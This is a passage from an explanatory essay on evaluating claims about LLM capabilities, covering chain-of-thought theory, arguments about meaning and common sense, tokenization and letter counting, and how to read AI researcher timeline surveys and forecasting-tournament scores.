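*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) reached a similar result with a different proof. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, added that a larger number of steps always makes some new problem solvable. For any reasonable budget of *r*(*n*) steps, with *r*(*n*) at least *n*, and any ε > 0, they proved that:

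CoT(*r*(*n*)) ⊊ CoT(*r*(*n*)^(1+ε))

The sign ⊊ means that the second class contains everything in the first and something more. For instance, some problems can be solved in about *n*^1.1 steps but not in about *n*. Anyone who claims that a model can't solve some kind of problem therefore has to specify how many steps the model may take.

The 2022 theorem is still true, but it didn't settle what deployed models can do, because they don't have to answer in one pass. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026), a survey of this research, says that most modern LLMs use intermediate reasoning of this kind. A model whose harness lets it run code can also write a short program and have an ordinary computer work out the shuffle.

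The later theorems don't show that a real model will solve any particular problem, either. They prove that suitable weights exist for a slightly idealised transformer, but training may not produce those weights in a real model. Merrill and Sabharwal also warn that running a large model for a polynomial number of steps is probably impractical. Most computer scientists believe that no polynomial amount of computing can solve every large scheduling puzzle exactly. If they are right, that limit applies even to a model that could run for that long, but it also applies to ordinary software, so it isn't a reason to think LLMs are specially limited.

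The one-pass theorem identified a real weakness. The 2023 paper reports that ChatGPT and GPT-4 failed at problems researchers had designed around these limits. The theorem is still a good reason to distrust a model that has to answer a many-step question immediately, for example because a company has switched off its reasoning to save money.

### The octopus and the moved table

Other in-principle arguments concern meaning or common sense, where nobody has a proof. In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), Bender and Koller (2020) argued that a system trained only on the form of language has "a priori no way to learn meaning". They defined form as the words themselves and meaning as the connection between the words and what a speaker intends to communicate, which usually involves something outside language.

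They illustrated this with a story about two people, stranded on separate islands, who send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns which messages tend to follow which, though it has never seen anything they refer to. One day it cuts the cable and starts replying in place of one of the islanders. Bender and Koller argued that the octopus could keep up small talk but would have no useful answer if the other islander described a new coconut catapult and asked for comments, or was being chased by a bear and asked how to make a weapon out of sticks.

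In an appendix, Bender and Koller gave GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, prompts about the bear and some simple sums. Its continuations were no help. One prompt was "Three plus five equals", and they argued that no pure language model could solve this problem.

That prediction failed almost immediately. Weeks before the paper appeared at a conference, OpenAI described GPT-3, which got two-digit additions right nearly every time after seeing a few examples. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 only to predict text, so it was a pure language model. Current chatbots can also give sensible advice about bears and catapults, but they are weaker evidence against the argument because it is about systems trained only on text, and developers have usually trained these chatbots on pictures, human ratings and automatically checked answers as well.

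The octopus was also a misleading comparison for an LLM, because it had overheard only two people's conversations, while an LLM's training text contains a lot about bears, sticks and levers.

Defenders of the argument reply that passing a test does not show understanding. *To Dissect an Octopus*, an essay on the site Neon Vagabond, calls the scenarios "illustrative, not diagnostic", in the sense that Bender and Koller used them to explain a claim about meaning, not as a test that would settle it. Bender and Koller argued that when an islander finds the octopus's small talk sensible, the islander is supplying the meaning.

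This may be right about understanding, but it makes the argument irrelevant to what AI can do. If no answer could ever show that a system understands, its lack of understanding doesn't predict any wrong answers. The accountant wants to know whether a tax memo is correct, and she can find that out without deciding whether its author understood it. Someone who thinks a lack of understanding will lead to mistakes has to say which mistakes.

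In a January 2022 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, named something he thought a model trained on text would never learn. Everyone knows that when you push a table, an object on it moves too. LeCun believed that no text in the world explained this, so not even a "GPT-5000" would learn it. Within about a year, ChatGPT could say what happens to the object.

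Even if LeCun was right that nobody had written the rule down, a model could still learn it from the many sentences about carried trays and spilled drinks that imply it. A correct answer to his example today is weak evidence that a model has done so, because it may have trained on the interview. LeCun was wrong to call the weakness permanent, but the weakness was real. On new car-wash puzzles that Wu and colleagues built, recent models often overlooked physical facts that they could state when asked directly.

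LeCun later put more weight on the amount of data. *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models*, a post on the blog Economist Writing Every Day, quotes his calculation. A large LLM trains on about 10¹⁴ bytes of text, which would take a person 400,000 years to read. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries roughly a megabyte per second, so the child has also received about 10¹⁴ bytes through sight. LeCun concluded that training on text alone will never lead to human-level intelligence.

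The arithmetic is correct, but a byte of text and a byte from the optic nerve may not be equally useful for learning. People blind from birth receive almost none of that visual data and are as intelligent as anyone else. The conclusion also applies only to systems that learn from text alone, which excludes many current products.

He has also argued that doing well on written tests proves less than people think. In a 2024 interview, quoted in *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun*, he asked why systems that seem smart can't learn to drive in 20 hours like a 17-year-old, or learn in one go to clear a table and fill a dishwasher like a ten-year-old. These are better challenges than the moved table because they specify both the task and the amount of practice, and a system can't meet them by having read the answer. In *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a conversation in the journal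 *Dædalus*, he said he had not expected such a simple kind of prediction to work so well for text.

### A prediction that held up

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) started from the same fact as the accountant, that LLMs learn by predicting text, but drew a more modest conclusion. (Autoregression means predicting each item in a sequence from the ones before it.) They reasoned that an LLM would be more accurate when the correct answer was a probable piece of text, even in tasks where probability should make no difference.

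One such task is decoding rot-13, a cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet. "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!" Shifting every letter back gives the right answer, whether or not the message makes sense.

To see why probability might matter anyway, suppose that the LLM looks for the most probable output given its input. By Bayes' rule, that probability is proportional to a product:

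P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

The first factor measures how well an output fits the coded message, and the second how common that output is as text. Only one decoding fits, so the first factor should be zero for all the others, and the second shouldn't affect the result. But neural networks rarely assign a probability of exactly zero. As an invented example, suppose the model gives the right decoding a fit of 0.9 and a wrong one a fit of 0.1, but the wrong one is 20 times as common. Multiplying the factors gives a ratio of 0.9 to 2, so the wrong answer scores higher. McCoy and colleagues claim only that LLMs' errors should look as if the models did this calculation, not that they actually do it.

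The researchers tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks. One was to decode sentences written in a cipher. The researchers took 100 sentences from a news site, then made a second set by replacing some of the words with unlikely ones and shuffling the word order, which gave strings such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" GPT-4 decoded 51% of the original sentences correctly but only 13% of the shuffled ones. On another task, reversing the order of the words, it scored 97% when the answer was an ordinary sentence and 53% when it was an improbable one.

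They also predicted that LLMs would do better on common tasks than on rare ones that are no harder. GPT-4 scored 42% when translating into the usual form of Pig Latin and 23% when translating into a rare variant. In one example, it correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but got the wrong answer when the numbers were 7/5 and 31.

McCoy and colleagues said only that some tasks would be harder for LLMs than others, and said explicitly that they were not calling any of them impossible. Better prompts could therefore raise the scores without refuting the argument. McCoy and colleagues also chose tasks that LLMs would often get wrong, so 13% is not an estimate of how often GPT-4 was right in everyday use.

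The predictions and results in the 2023 paper appeared together, so readers have to trust that the predictions came first. OpenAI's o1, which came out a year later, allowed a fairer test. OpenAI had trained it by reinforcement learning to reason through problems in steps, so the effect of probability might well have disappeared. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) found that the effect remained. On the rot-13 cipher, o1 did much better than GPT-4, but its accuracy still ranged from 47% for the least probable sentences to 92% for the most probable.

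With o1, the gap between common and rare tasks mostly closed. The model scored 100% at forming acronyms from the first letters of words and 99.9% at forming them from the second letters. The gap reappeared on some harder versions, such as sorting words that all began with the same letter. o1 also tended to use more reasoning tokens when the right answer was improbable, which suggests that those cases were harder for it even when it got them right.

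No one seems to have published the same tests on models from 2025 or 2026. Newer models may be so good at short ciphers that any remaining gap would show only on harder ones. McCoy and colleagues suggest that running Python code might overcome the problem, and a program that shifts letters works equally well on meaningful text and nonsense. The prediction is about what a model writes by itself, so it may not hold for a product that uses such tools.

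The accountant can use this argument to see where to be careful. When the correct answer is unusual, an LLM may give the ordinary rule instead of a rare exception, or cite a rule that looks right but does not exist. The experiments did not include tax questions, but the chatbot's invented rule looks like this kind of error.

### Why chatbots miscounted letters

In 2024 many people noticed that chatbots couldn't count the r's in "strawberry". The usual explanation was that an LLM reads tokens instead of letters. A tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, may split the word into "str", "aw" and "berry", and the model then receives a number for each piece. *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* (2025) tested GPT-4o on 7,790 words, and the model often miscounted the r's in them. Some people concluded that LLMs can't count letters because they never see any.

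They were right that the model receives tokens, but it doesn't follow that the model can't count letters. It could learn how many r's each token contains and add them up, which gives 1 + 0 + 2 = 3 for "strawberry". *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) proves that this works for any text. The table of counts the model would have to learn is finite because the list of possible tokens is finite. Models had learned much of this information by 2023. When McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to spell 1,000 single-token words, both got more than 99% right.

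Researchers disagree about how much tokens contribute to errors in counting letters. *Tokenization Constraints in LLMs* (2025) got no meaningful counts when the tokenizer split strings of letters in its usual way, but did with other splits. It also found more errors for common letters such as *e* than for rare ones. In *CharBench* (2025), accuracy depended more on how many times the letter occurred than on how the tokenizer split the word.

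*Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) shows ChatGPT 5 and Claude 4.5 failing on slight variations of the strawberry question in November 2025, although by March 2026 the guide *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) described the error in the past tense. Made-up words and misspellings with an extra *r* also caused errors. The researchers looked for these few examples on purpose, so the examples don't show how common such errors were. The paper also presents signs that developers had trained recent models on the strawberry question itself. If they did, a correct answer to it is almost no evidence that a model can count letters.

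Small models that people can run on their own computers were still doing badly. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) tested versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma and found accuracy close to the 33% expected from random guessing. The Qwen and Gemma models gave the same count, usually 1, almost every time. The claim that "LLMs can't count letters" is therefore fair for some small models answering without tools, but false for any model that can write and run a one-line program to count them.

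### What the public thinks an LLM does

Most people who argue about AI have never heard of tokens or TC⁰, but they have some idea of how a chatbot answers questions. *How do people think AI works?* (2026), a blog post by Punya Mishra, describes a survey on this by the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank. About 45% of respondents thought that AI looks up the exact answer in a database, and 21% thought that it follows a script of prewritten responses. Only 28% chose the correct option, that it uses patterns it has learned to guess which words should come next.

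On another question, college graduates, frequent users and the youngest adults were more likely to answer correctly, while older people tended to think programmers had written rules for the AI to follow.

Each of these beliefs encourages different mistakes. The expectations in the table are what someone could reasonably infer from each belief, not survey results.

| Belief | Expectation it encourages | Why the expectation is wrong |
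|---|---|---|
| AI looks up answers in a database | A precise answer must have a real source | The model composes its answers and can invent a rule or a citation |
| AI follows a prewritten script | It can handle only questions that somebody foresaw | It can answer questions that nobody has asked before |
| Programmers wrote its rules | Its makers have a list of what it can do, and can correct the faulty rule after a mistake | Its abilities are spread across its weights, and people discover them by testing |
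| AI only predicts the next word, so it can't calculate | It will fail at any problem that isn't in its training text | Training on prediction can produce methods that work on new problems, and the product may have tools |

The belief that answers come from a database is partly true of chatbots that search the web. But even after a search, the model writes the answer itself and may misreport what it found. The belief would also explain why the accountant reacted so strongly to the invented rule, since someone who expects a reference work would take such an error to mean that the product is broken. A person who expected newly written text would check every citation and might still find the rest of the draft useful.

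People can also think too highly of AI in general. *Close encounters of the AI kind* (Rainie, 2025), a survey of American adults, found that 49% of LLM users thought the models were smarter than themselves. The models may be smarter at some tasks, but a user who believes they are smarter in general has no reason to expect one to pass a hard exam and then fail at something easy.

*Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) reports that people with less AI literacy, meaning factual knowledge about AI, were typically more interested in having AI do things for them. This pattern appeared in data from several countries and in six further studies. People surveyed for the paper had expected the opposite.

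Tully and colleagues found that people who knew less about AI were more likely to see it as magical, and to feel awe when it did something that seemed to require human qualities. Differences in how capable or ethical people thought AI was, or in how much they feared it, did not explain why the less knowledgeable were keener on it. The pattern depended on the task, and tasks that didn't seem to need human qualities gave people less reason for awe.

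Enthusiasm about AI is therefore poor evidence that someone knows how it works, and reluctance to use it is poor evidence of ignorance. A teaching summary of the study, the American Marketing Association's *Those Who Know Less About AI Are More Likely to Adopt It* (2025), warns that advertising AI as magic may also lead customers to overestimate it. That is plausible, but the study's main finding is about willingness to use AI, and someone can be eager to try a product without any firm belief about how well it works.

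## Reading surveys of AI researchers

People often cite surveys when they argue about when AI will be able to do something. A claim such as "AI researchers expect it by 2042" reports what the people who answered believed at the time, about the question as they read it, rather than a fact about AI. Before relying on the date, it helps to know who received the survey, who replied, how it defined the event, and whether it asked for a year or a probability.

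### Predictions that people chose to publish

Early evidence about expert opinion came from published predictions. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed a database of predictions made since 1950, compiled by the Singularity Institute, a research organisation concerned with advanced AI. Of the 257 predictions, 95 gave a date for human-level AI, most often 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. A 2014 follow-up with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh added case studies of famous predictions.

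Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts and non-experts made indistinguishable predictions, but this finding, which people still repeat, came from a misread column in the database. In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, pointed out that the database did not record who was an expert. The column recorded how each person arrived at a prediction, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had misread it. Their paper is therefore not evidence that expertise makes no difference.

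The cluster at 15 to 25 years doesn't depend on that column, but it may partly reflect who publishes predictions. Someone who thinks human-level AI is 20 years away probably has more reason to write about it than someone who thinks it is 200 years away. A survey reduces this problem by asking everyone on a list the same question, although they can still decline to answer.

### Who received the survey and who replied

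Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013 for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They asked when there would be a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence", which they defined as a machine that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human.

| Group | Invited | Replied | Median year for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 (49%) | 2048 |
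| Attendees of two AGI conferences | 111 | 72 (65%) | 2040 |
| Members of the Greek AI association | about 250 | 26 (10%) | 2050 |
| The 100 most cited living AI authors | 100 | 29 (29%) | 2050 |
| All | 549 | 170 (31%) | 2040 |

The overall median of 2040 matches the median of only one of the four groups, people who attend AGI conferences. They tend to believe that the field should be working towards general AI, and they were the most likely to reply, so they made up 42% of the respondents. The other three groups' medians were eight to ten years later. Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted the conferences that the first two groups attended, which probably helps to explain the high response rates.

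Older polls that Müller and Bostrom collected differ even more. At a 2006 conference marking 50 years of AI research, 41% of the 123 people who answered thought it would take machines more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% chose "never". Among 21 people polled at an AGI conference three years later, the median estimate for a 50% chance of AI doing research worthy of a Nobel Prize was 2045. The two polls differed in both their questions and their audiences.

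AI Impacts has since run the largest surveys, inviting researchers who had recently published at leading AI conferences or in leading AI journals. The figures for 2022 and 2023 and the dates from 2016 come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues. AI Impacts published the fourth survey in September 2026, and its figures here come from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio.

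| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | 50% chance that machines can do every task | 50% chance that machines can do every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

The researchers surveyed have come to expect human-level AI sooner. Their forecast date for AI that can do every task was 45 years away in 2016, 24 years away in 2023 and 18 years away at the end of 2024. The date barely changed between 2016 and 2022, then moved 13 years earlier in the survey that followed the launch of ChatGPT.

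A response rate of 10% or 15% is normal for such a large survey, but the people who reply may hold unusual views. AI Impacts tried to prevent this by paying participants and revealing little about the subject in the invitation. Grace and colleagues found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, and that only 7.6% of respondents had thought extensively about when AI would become smarter than people, so enthusiasts for the topic did not dominate the sample. But some critics declined to take part. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI association, who read the 2023 questions and chose not to answer because he thought many of them were written from the viewpoint of people who fear that AI will wipe out humanity.

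The invitation list can also leave people out. For the 2024 survey, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six venues in 2023. Portfolio reports that the survey's researchers think it probably under-represents staff at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at those venues. The answers were also more than 18 months old when they were published. Respondents gave them before Anthropic released Claude Code and before any AI reached the gold-medal standard at the mathematics olympiad, so citing "a survey published last month" would mislead readers about what researchers think now.

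Newer polls may be much smaller. *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, on the Romanian technology site Playtech, describes an October 2026 poll in which Cybernews questioned 103 researchers. Of these, 23 (about 22%) thought AGI already existed. Even if the 103 were a random sample, the margin of error would be about eight percentage points either way. The poll defined AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, a much lower standard than doing every task better than anyone.

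### What the question meant by human-level AI

Müller and Bostrom's "high-level machine intelligence" can do most professions as well as a typical human. AI Impacts uses the same phrase for something much harder to achieve:

> "when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers"

Respondents are asked to ignore tasks such as jury service, where being human is itself an advantage, and to consider what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang et al., 2022), which reports a 2019 survey, used a third definition, under which machines can do all or almost all tasks that humans can do now. A trend drawn through the dates from these surveys would partly reflect changes in the definition.

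Even within one survey, the wording of a question can change the forecast by decades. AI Impacts asks some respondents when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people ("high-level machine intelligence") and others when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply ("full automation of labor"). Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Yet the 2023 forecast was a 50% chance of the first by 2047 and of the second by 2116, a gap of 69 years. At the end of 2024 the gap was still 56 years.

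Grace and colleagues don't know why the gap is so large. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before respondents in the other group answered about all occupations, they gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named a job they thought would be among the last to go. Imagining particular jobs may have reminded them of obstacles that the phrase "every task" doesn't bring to mind. The combined answers don't describe one coherent future, but this doesn't show that individual researchers contradicted themselves, because different people answered the two questions (in 2023, 1,714 about tasks and 774 about occupations). In *AI Impacts Survey*, Zvi Mowshowitz asked whether respondents really expect AI that does everything better than people, followed by generations in which it doesn't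 take over the work.

In the question about occupations, AI Impacts also told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption". Firms' slowness to adopt new technology therefore shouldn't explain the gap, although some respondents may have considered it anyway. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, describes full automation differently, as requiring economic deployment as well as capability.

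The engineer could therefore tell the accountant that researchers expect machines to surpass people at everything by 2042, and she could reply that the same researchers don't expect machines to be able to do every job until 2098. Both would be quoting the latest survey correctly, but each would be omitting the forecast the other cited.

Another result in the 2023 survey is closer to the earlier date. AI Impacts asked respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they started working in it. An area that had covered 40% of the distance in ten years, for example, would need another 15 years to cover the rest at the same speed. The median from this method was 19 years, compared with 24 years for every task and 93 for every occupation. The method assumes steady progress, although most respondents thought progress had sped up during their careers,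 and it covers only the areas in which AI researchers work.

### Asking for a year or for a probability

AI Impacts also words its questions about dates in two forms. In the "fixed-probabilities" form, respondents give the years by which they think the event has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening. In the "fixed-years" form, they give the chance that it will happen within set periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. Both forms measure the same beliefs, so they should produce roughly the same date.

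In the 2023 survey, respondents who gave years expected high-level machine intelligence to have a 50% chance of arriving within 17 years, or by about 2040, while those who gave probabilities put the same chance at 34 years, or about 2057. The published date of 2047 combines the two. In the 2016 and 2022 surveys, respondents who gave probabilities also expected AI later than those who gave years, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Its cause is unclear, but a question that mentions a 50-year period may make distant dates seem more reasonable.

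Despite these effects, the surveys are still useful, though they are better at showing how opinion has moved than at giving an exact date. AI Impacts used both forms of the question in 2022 and 2023, so the wording can't explain why the date came forward by 13 years between the two surveys. Even the longer of the two 2023 figures, 34 years, was shorter than the combined figure of 37 years in 2022.

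A less obvious source of variation is the way researchers turn thousands of answers into one year. Suppose someone sees a 20% chance within 10 years, 40% within 20 and 70% within 50. Their 50% point lies somewhere between 20 and 50 years, and an analyst has to fit a curve through the three answers to find it. AI Impacts fits a kind of curve called a gamma distribution to each person's answers, which gives *F*ᵢ(*t*), the probability that person *i* assigns to the event happening by year *t*. It then averages the curves of all *N* people:

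*F*(*t*) = (*F*₁(*t*) + *F*₂(*t*) + … + *F*ₙ(*t*)) / *N*

The published date is the year in which *F*(*t*) reaches 50%. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) notes that fitting the curves and combining them both require judgement. Such choices can matter a lot. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the median year respondents gave for a 50% chance was 2040, but the mean was 2081 because a few people gave dates far in the future. Neither figure includes the 4% who answered "never".

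Saying that experts expect high-level machine intelligence in 2047 also hides how much they disagree. Individual forecasts in the 2023 survey vary widely, and the combined forecast gave a 10% chance by 2027 as well as a 50% chance by 2047.

Answers to questions about danger are also sensitive to wording. According to AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power. Other respondents were asked how likely this was to happen because people failed to control AI, and their median was 10%, even though the narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one. But only about 150 people were asked each question, and many answers were near 5% or 10%, so the difference may be due to chance.

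### Whether the more expert respondents answered differently

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, the paper on the 2016 survey, found that neither researchers' seniority nor their citation counts predicted their dates for high-level machine intelligence. If AI research taught people when human-level AI would arrive, we might expect the most experienced researchers to answer differently from beginners.

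Forecasts varied with where respondents came from. On average, those who took their undergraduate degree in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence in 30 years, while those who took it in North America expected it in 74. Grace and colleagues found a significant difference in the same direction in 2022 and 2023. Both groups publish at the same conferences and read the same papers, so technical knowledge alone is unlikely to explain a gap of 44 years. At least one of the two averages must also be wrong by many years.

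Researchers' views may also depend on where they work. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) draws on interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Academics were more sceptical than staff at the leading AI companies that AI would set off explosive growth by improving itself. The company staff may know about results that outsiders haven't seen. They have also chosen to work at companies trying to build such systems, and may own shares in those companies. Interviews with 25 people can't show how much each of these factors explains the difference.

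There is less evidence on whether thinking hard about the question changes researchers' answers. In the AI Impacts surveys, people who had thought more about the risks of AI gave higher probabilities to extremely bad outcomes. But they may have thought more about the risks because they were already worried, and the result is about how dangerous AI might be, not how soon it will arrive.

These results fit Kahneman and Klein's condition about feedback. More senior researchers have run more experiments, but they can't yet check whether a forecast for 2047 is right.

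### Forecasts that can now be checked

Nobody can yet score a forecast for 2047, but the surveys also covered narrower achievements. In 2023, AI Impacts asked about 39 tasks and counted a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could make AI do it within a year. This definition makes exact scoring difficult, because a task could become feasible before anyone tries it. The table compares some forecasts with what has happened.

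| Milestone | Forecast year for a 50% chance | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Pass a school exam for nine-year-olds | 2030 (AGI conference, 2009) | Reached early; by the end of 2025 leading models scored above 90% on undergraduate-level questions |
| Write a good high-school history essay | 2026 (2016 survey) | Reached about three years early |
| Drive a truck | 2027 (2016 survey) | Respondents in 2022 and 2023 gave later dates |
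| Prove theorems publishable in top mathematics journals | 2045 (2023 survey) | Partly reached by 2026 |
| Solve long-standing unsolved problems in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem | 2050 (2023 survey) | Arguably reached by 2026, by OpenAI's account |

The two dates from 2023 come from VentureBeat, which gives them as 22 and 27 years ahead. Whether AI has reached these milestones depends on the wording. The full survey question was about AI that comes up with publishable theorems and proves them routinely and without help. The AI refutation of Erdős's conjecture in May 2026 is surely publishable, but Yang-Hui He's lecture suggests that AI was not yet coming up with the theorems to prove, so the milestone is only partly reached. The last row refers to the cycle double cover conjecture, which is decades old but is not one of the seven Millennium Prize problems.

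Even on a strict reading, the respondents seem to have been far too cautious about mathematics. They expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could do either of these things. They may have wrongly assumed, contrary to Moravec's paradox, that what is hardest for people comes last for machines.

The forecasts erred in both directions. AI Impacts had asked about 18 of the tasks in 2016, and for 15 of them the later respondents gave later dates than the 2016 respondents had. The dates for truck drivers, surgeons and retail salespeople also moved later. Researchers in 2016 had apparently expected too much too soon from machines that deal with the physical world and underestimated what machines could do with text.

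Some of the caution comes from the survey's method. The list included every task from 2016, even ones that AI Impacts might have judged already done. One was writing simple Python code from a description and examples, which GPT-4 could do when the survey went out in October 2023. The fitted curves begin at the date of the survey, so the combined answer always puts a task in the future, even if most respondents think AI can already do it.

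### Experts' hopes and the public's

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked AI experts and the public many of the same questions for *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 US-based experts found through recent AI conferences. Among the experts, 56% thought AI would have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public.

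This result concerns whether AI will be good for the country, but people sometimes cite it as evidence that the public doubts what AI will be able to do. A person can expect AI to become very capable and still dread the consequences. Experts may also be more hopeful because they enjoy the technology and earn a living from it.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel is a better comparison for forecasts of capability. According to Portfolio, the public expected less progress than experts did on 71% of the panel's questions. The public seems to expect both slower progress and worse results than experts do.

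Pew's question about employment shows why beliefs about what AI will be able to do need separating from fears about jobs. In its survey, 64% of the public thought AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, compared with 39% of the experts. If people's fears about work depended only on how capable they thought AI would become, the experts should have been more worried. The accountant may doubt that a chatbot will ever do her job properly and still expect to lose it, because her firm could settle for a cheaper, worse service.

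## Comparing the forecasting records of experts, skilled forecasters and the public

A survey can show what people believe about the future of AI, but not whose beliefs deserve more weight. To find that out, somebody has to put the same precise questions to different groups, keep the answers and wait. The Forecasting Research Institute has been doing this since 2022. Its chief scientist, Philip Tetlock, began collecting experts' predictions because eminent analysts of the cold war disagreed about how it was even going, as Harford (2026) recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*

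The Forecasting Research Institute compares experts and the public with superforecasters. According to its *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, some superforecasters earned the title by ranking among the most accurate 2% in a tournament sponsored by IARPA, a research agency of the American intelligence services. Good Judgment, a company that runs forecasting tournaments, certified the others. A 2015 study cited in Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* found that superforecasters could predict events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. They built their records mostly on geopolitical questions, so it was unclear whether they would do as well on technology.

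### How to score a probability

Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance that an AI system will pass a certain exam this year. If it passes, she looks right, but so does someone who said 51% or 99%. The Brier score tells them apart. It is the squared distance between the forecast and what happened:

Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

Here *p* is the forecast probability, and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Our forecaster gets 0.09 if the system passes and 0.49 if it fails, while someone who says 50% to everything always gets 0.25.

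Forecasters can't improve their expected Brier score by exaggerating. If the real chance of the event is *q*, the average score for a forecast of *p* is:

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The first term on the right is zero only when *p* equals *q*. Someone who believes 70% but says 100% to sound decisive can expect a score of 0.30 instead of 0.21. The second term depends only on how unpredictable the event is, so comparing two people's scores is fair only if they answered the same questions.

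Some tournaments instead use a logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It penalizes confident mistakes much more than the Brier score does. If an event happens, a forecaster who gave it a 1% chance gets a Brier score of 0.98, and one who gave it a 0.01% chance gets 1.00, which is only slightly worse. The second forecaster's logarithmic score is twice as bad as the first's.

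Under either rule, it takes many questions for luck to average out. Suppose every event on a list has a 70% chance of happening, and one forecaster always says 70% while another always says 60%. The first scores better by an average of 0.01 Brier points per question, but chance moves the difference by about 0.09 on any one question. They would need to answer roughly 340 independent questions before the first forecaster's expected lead was twice its standard error. Records of forecasts about AI are much shorter than that.

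### The 2022 tournament

Between June and October 2022, the institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 experts and superforecasters made predictions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. It rewarded them for accurate forecasts and for arguments that persuaded others. The tournament ended just before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares the groups' scores on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had answers by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups were 0.18 standard deviations apart, roughly the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and the difference was not statistically significant. With only 38 questions,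 a modest difference in skill could easily have gone undetected.

The institute also collected forecasts from a sample of educated members of the public, who did much worse. They scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would put them at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament.

Individual experts and superforecasters failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that continued the current trend. The questions favoured the formulas, because many were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Assuming no change usually works for forecasting whether a country will use a nuclear weapon, but it would have badly underestimated AI test scores after 2022.

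Combining forecasts improved accuracy more than picking the right kind of forecaster. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts. There was weak evidence that the median also beat the no-change formula, but none that it beat trend extrapolation.

The arithmetic is easier to see with an average than a median. Suppose two people give an event 60% and 90%, and it happens. Their Brier scores are 0.16 and 0.01, which average 0.085. The average of their forecasts is 75%, which gets a better score of 0.0625. The average forecast's Brier score is always at least as good as the forecasters' average score, and its advantage grows as they disagree more. But if everyone errs in the same direction, averaging leaves most of the error.

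### Four questions about AI

Nearly everyone in the tournament erred in the same direction on AI. Four of the resolved questions were about how well AI systems would do on tests. Three covered the benchmarks MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). The fourth asked when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a standard AI systems reached in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome of each question.

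| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
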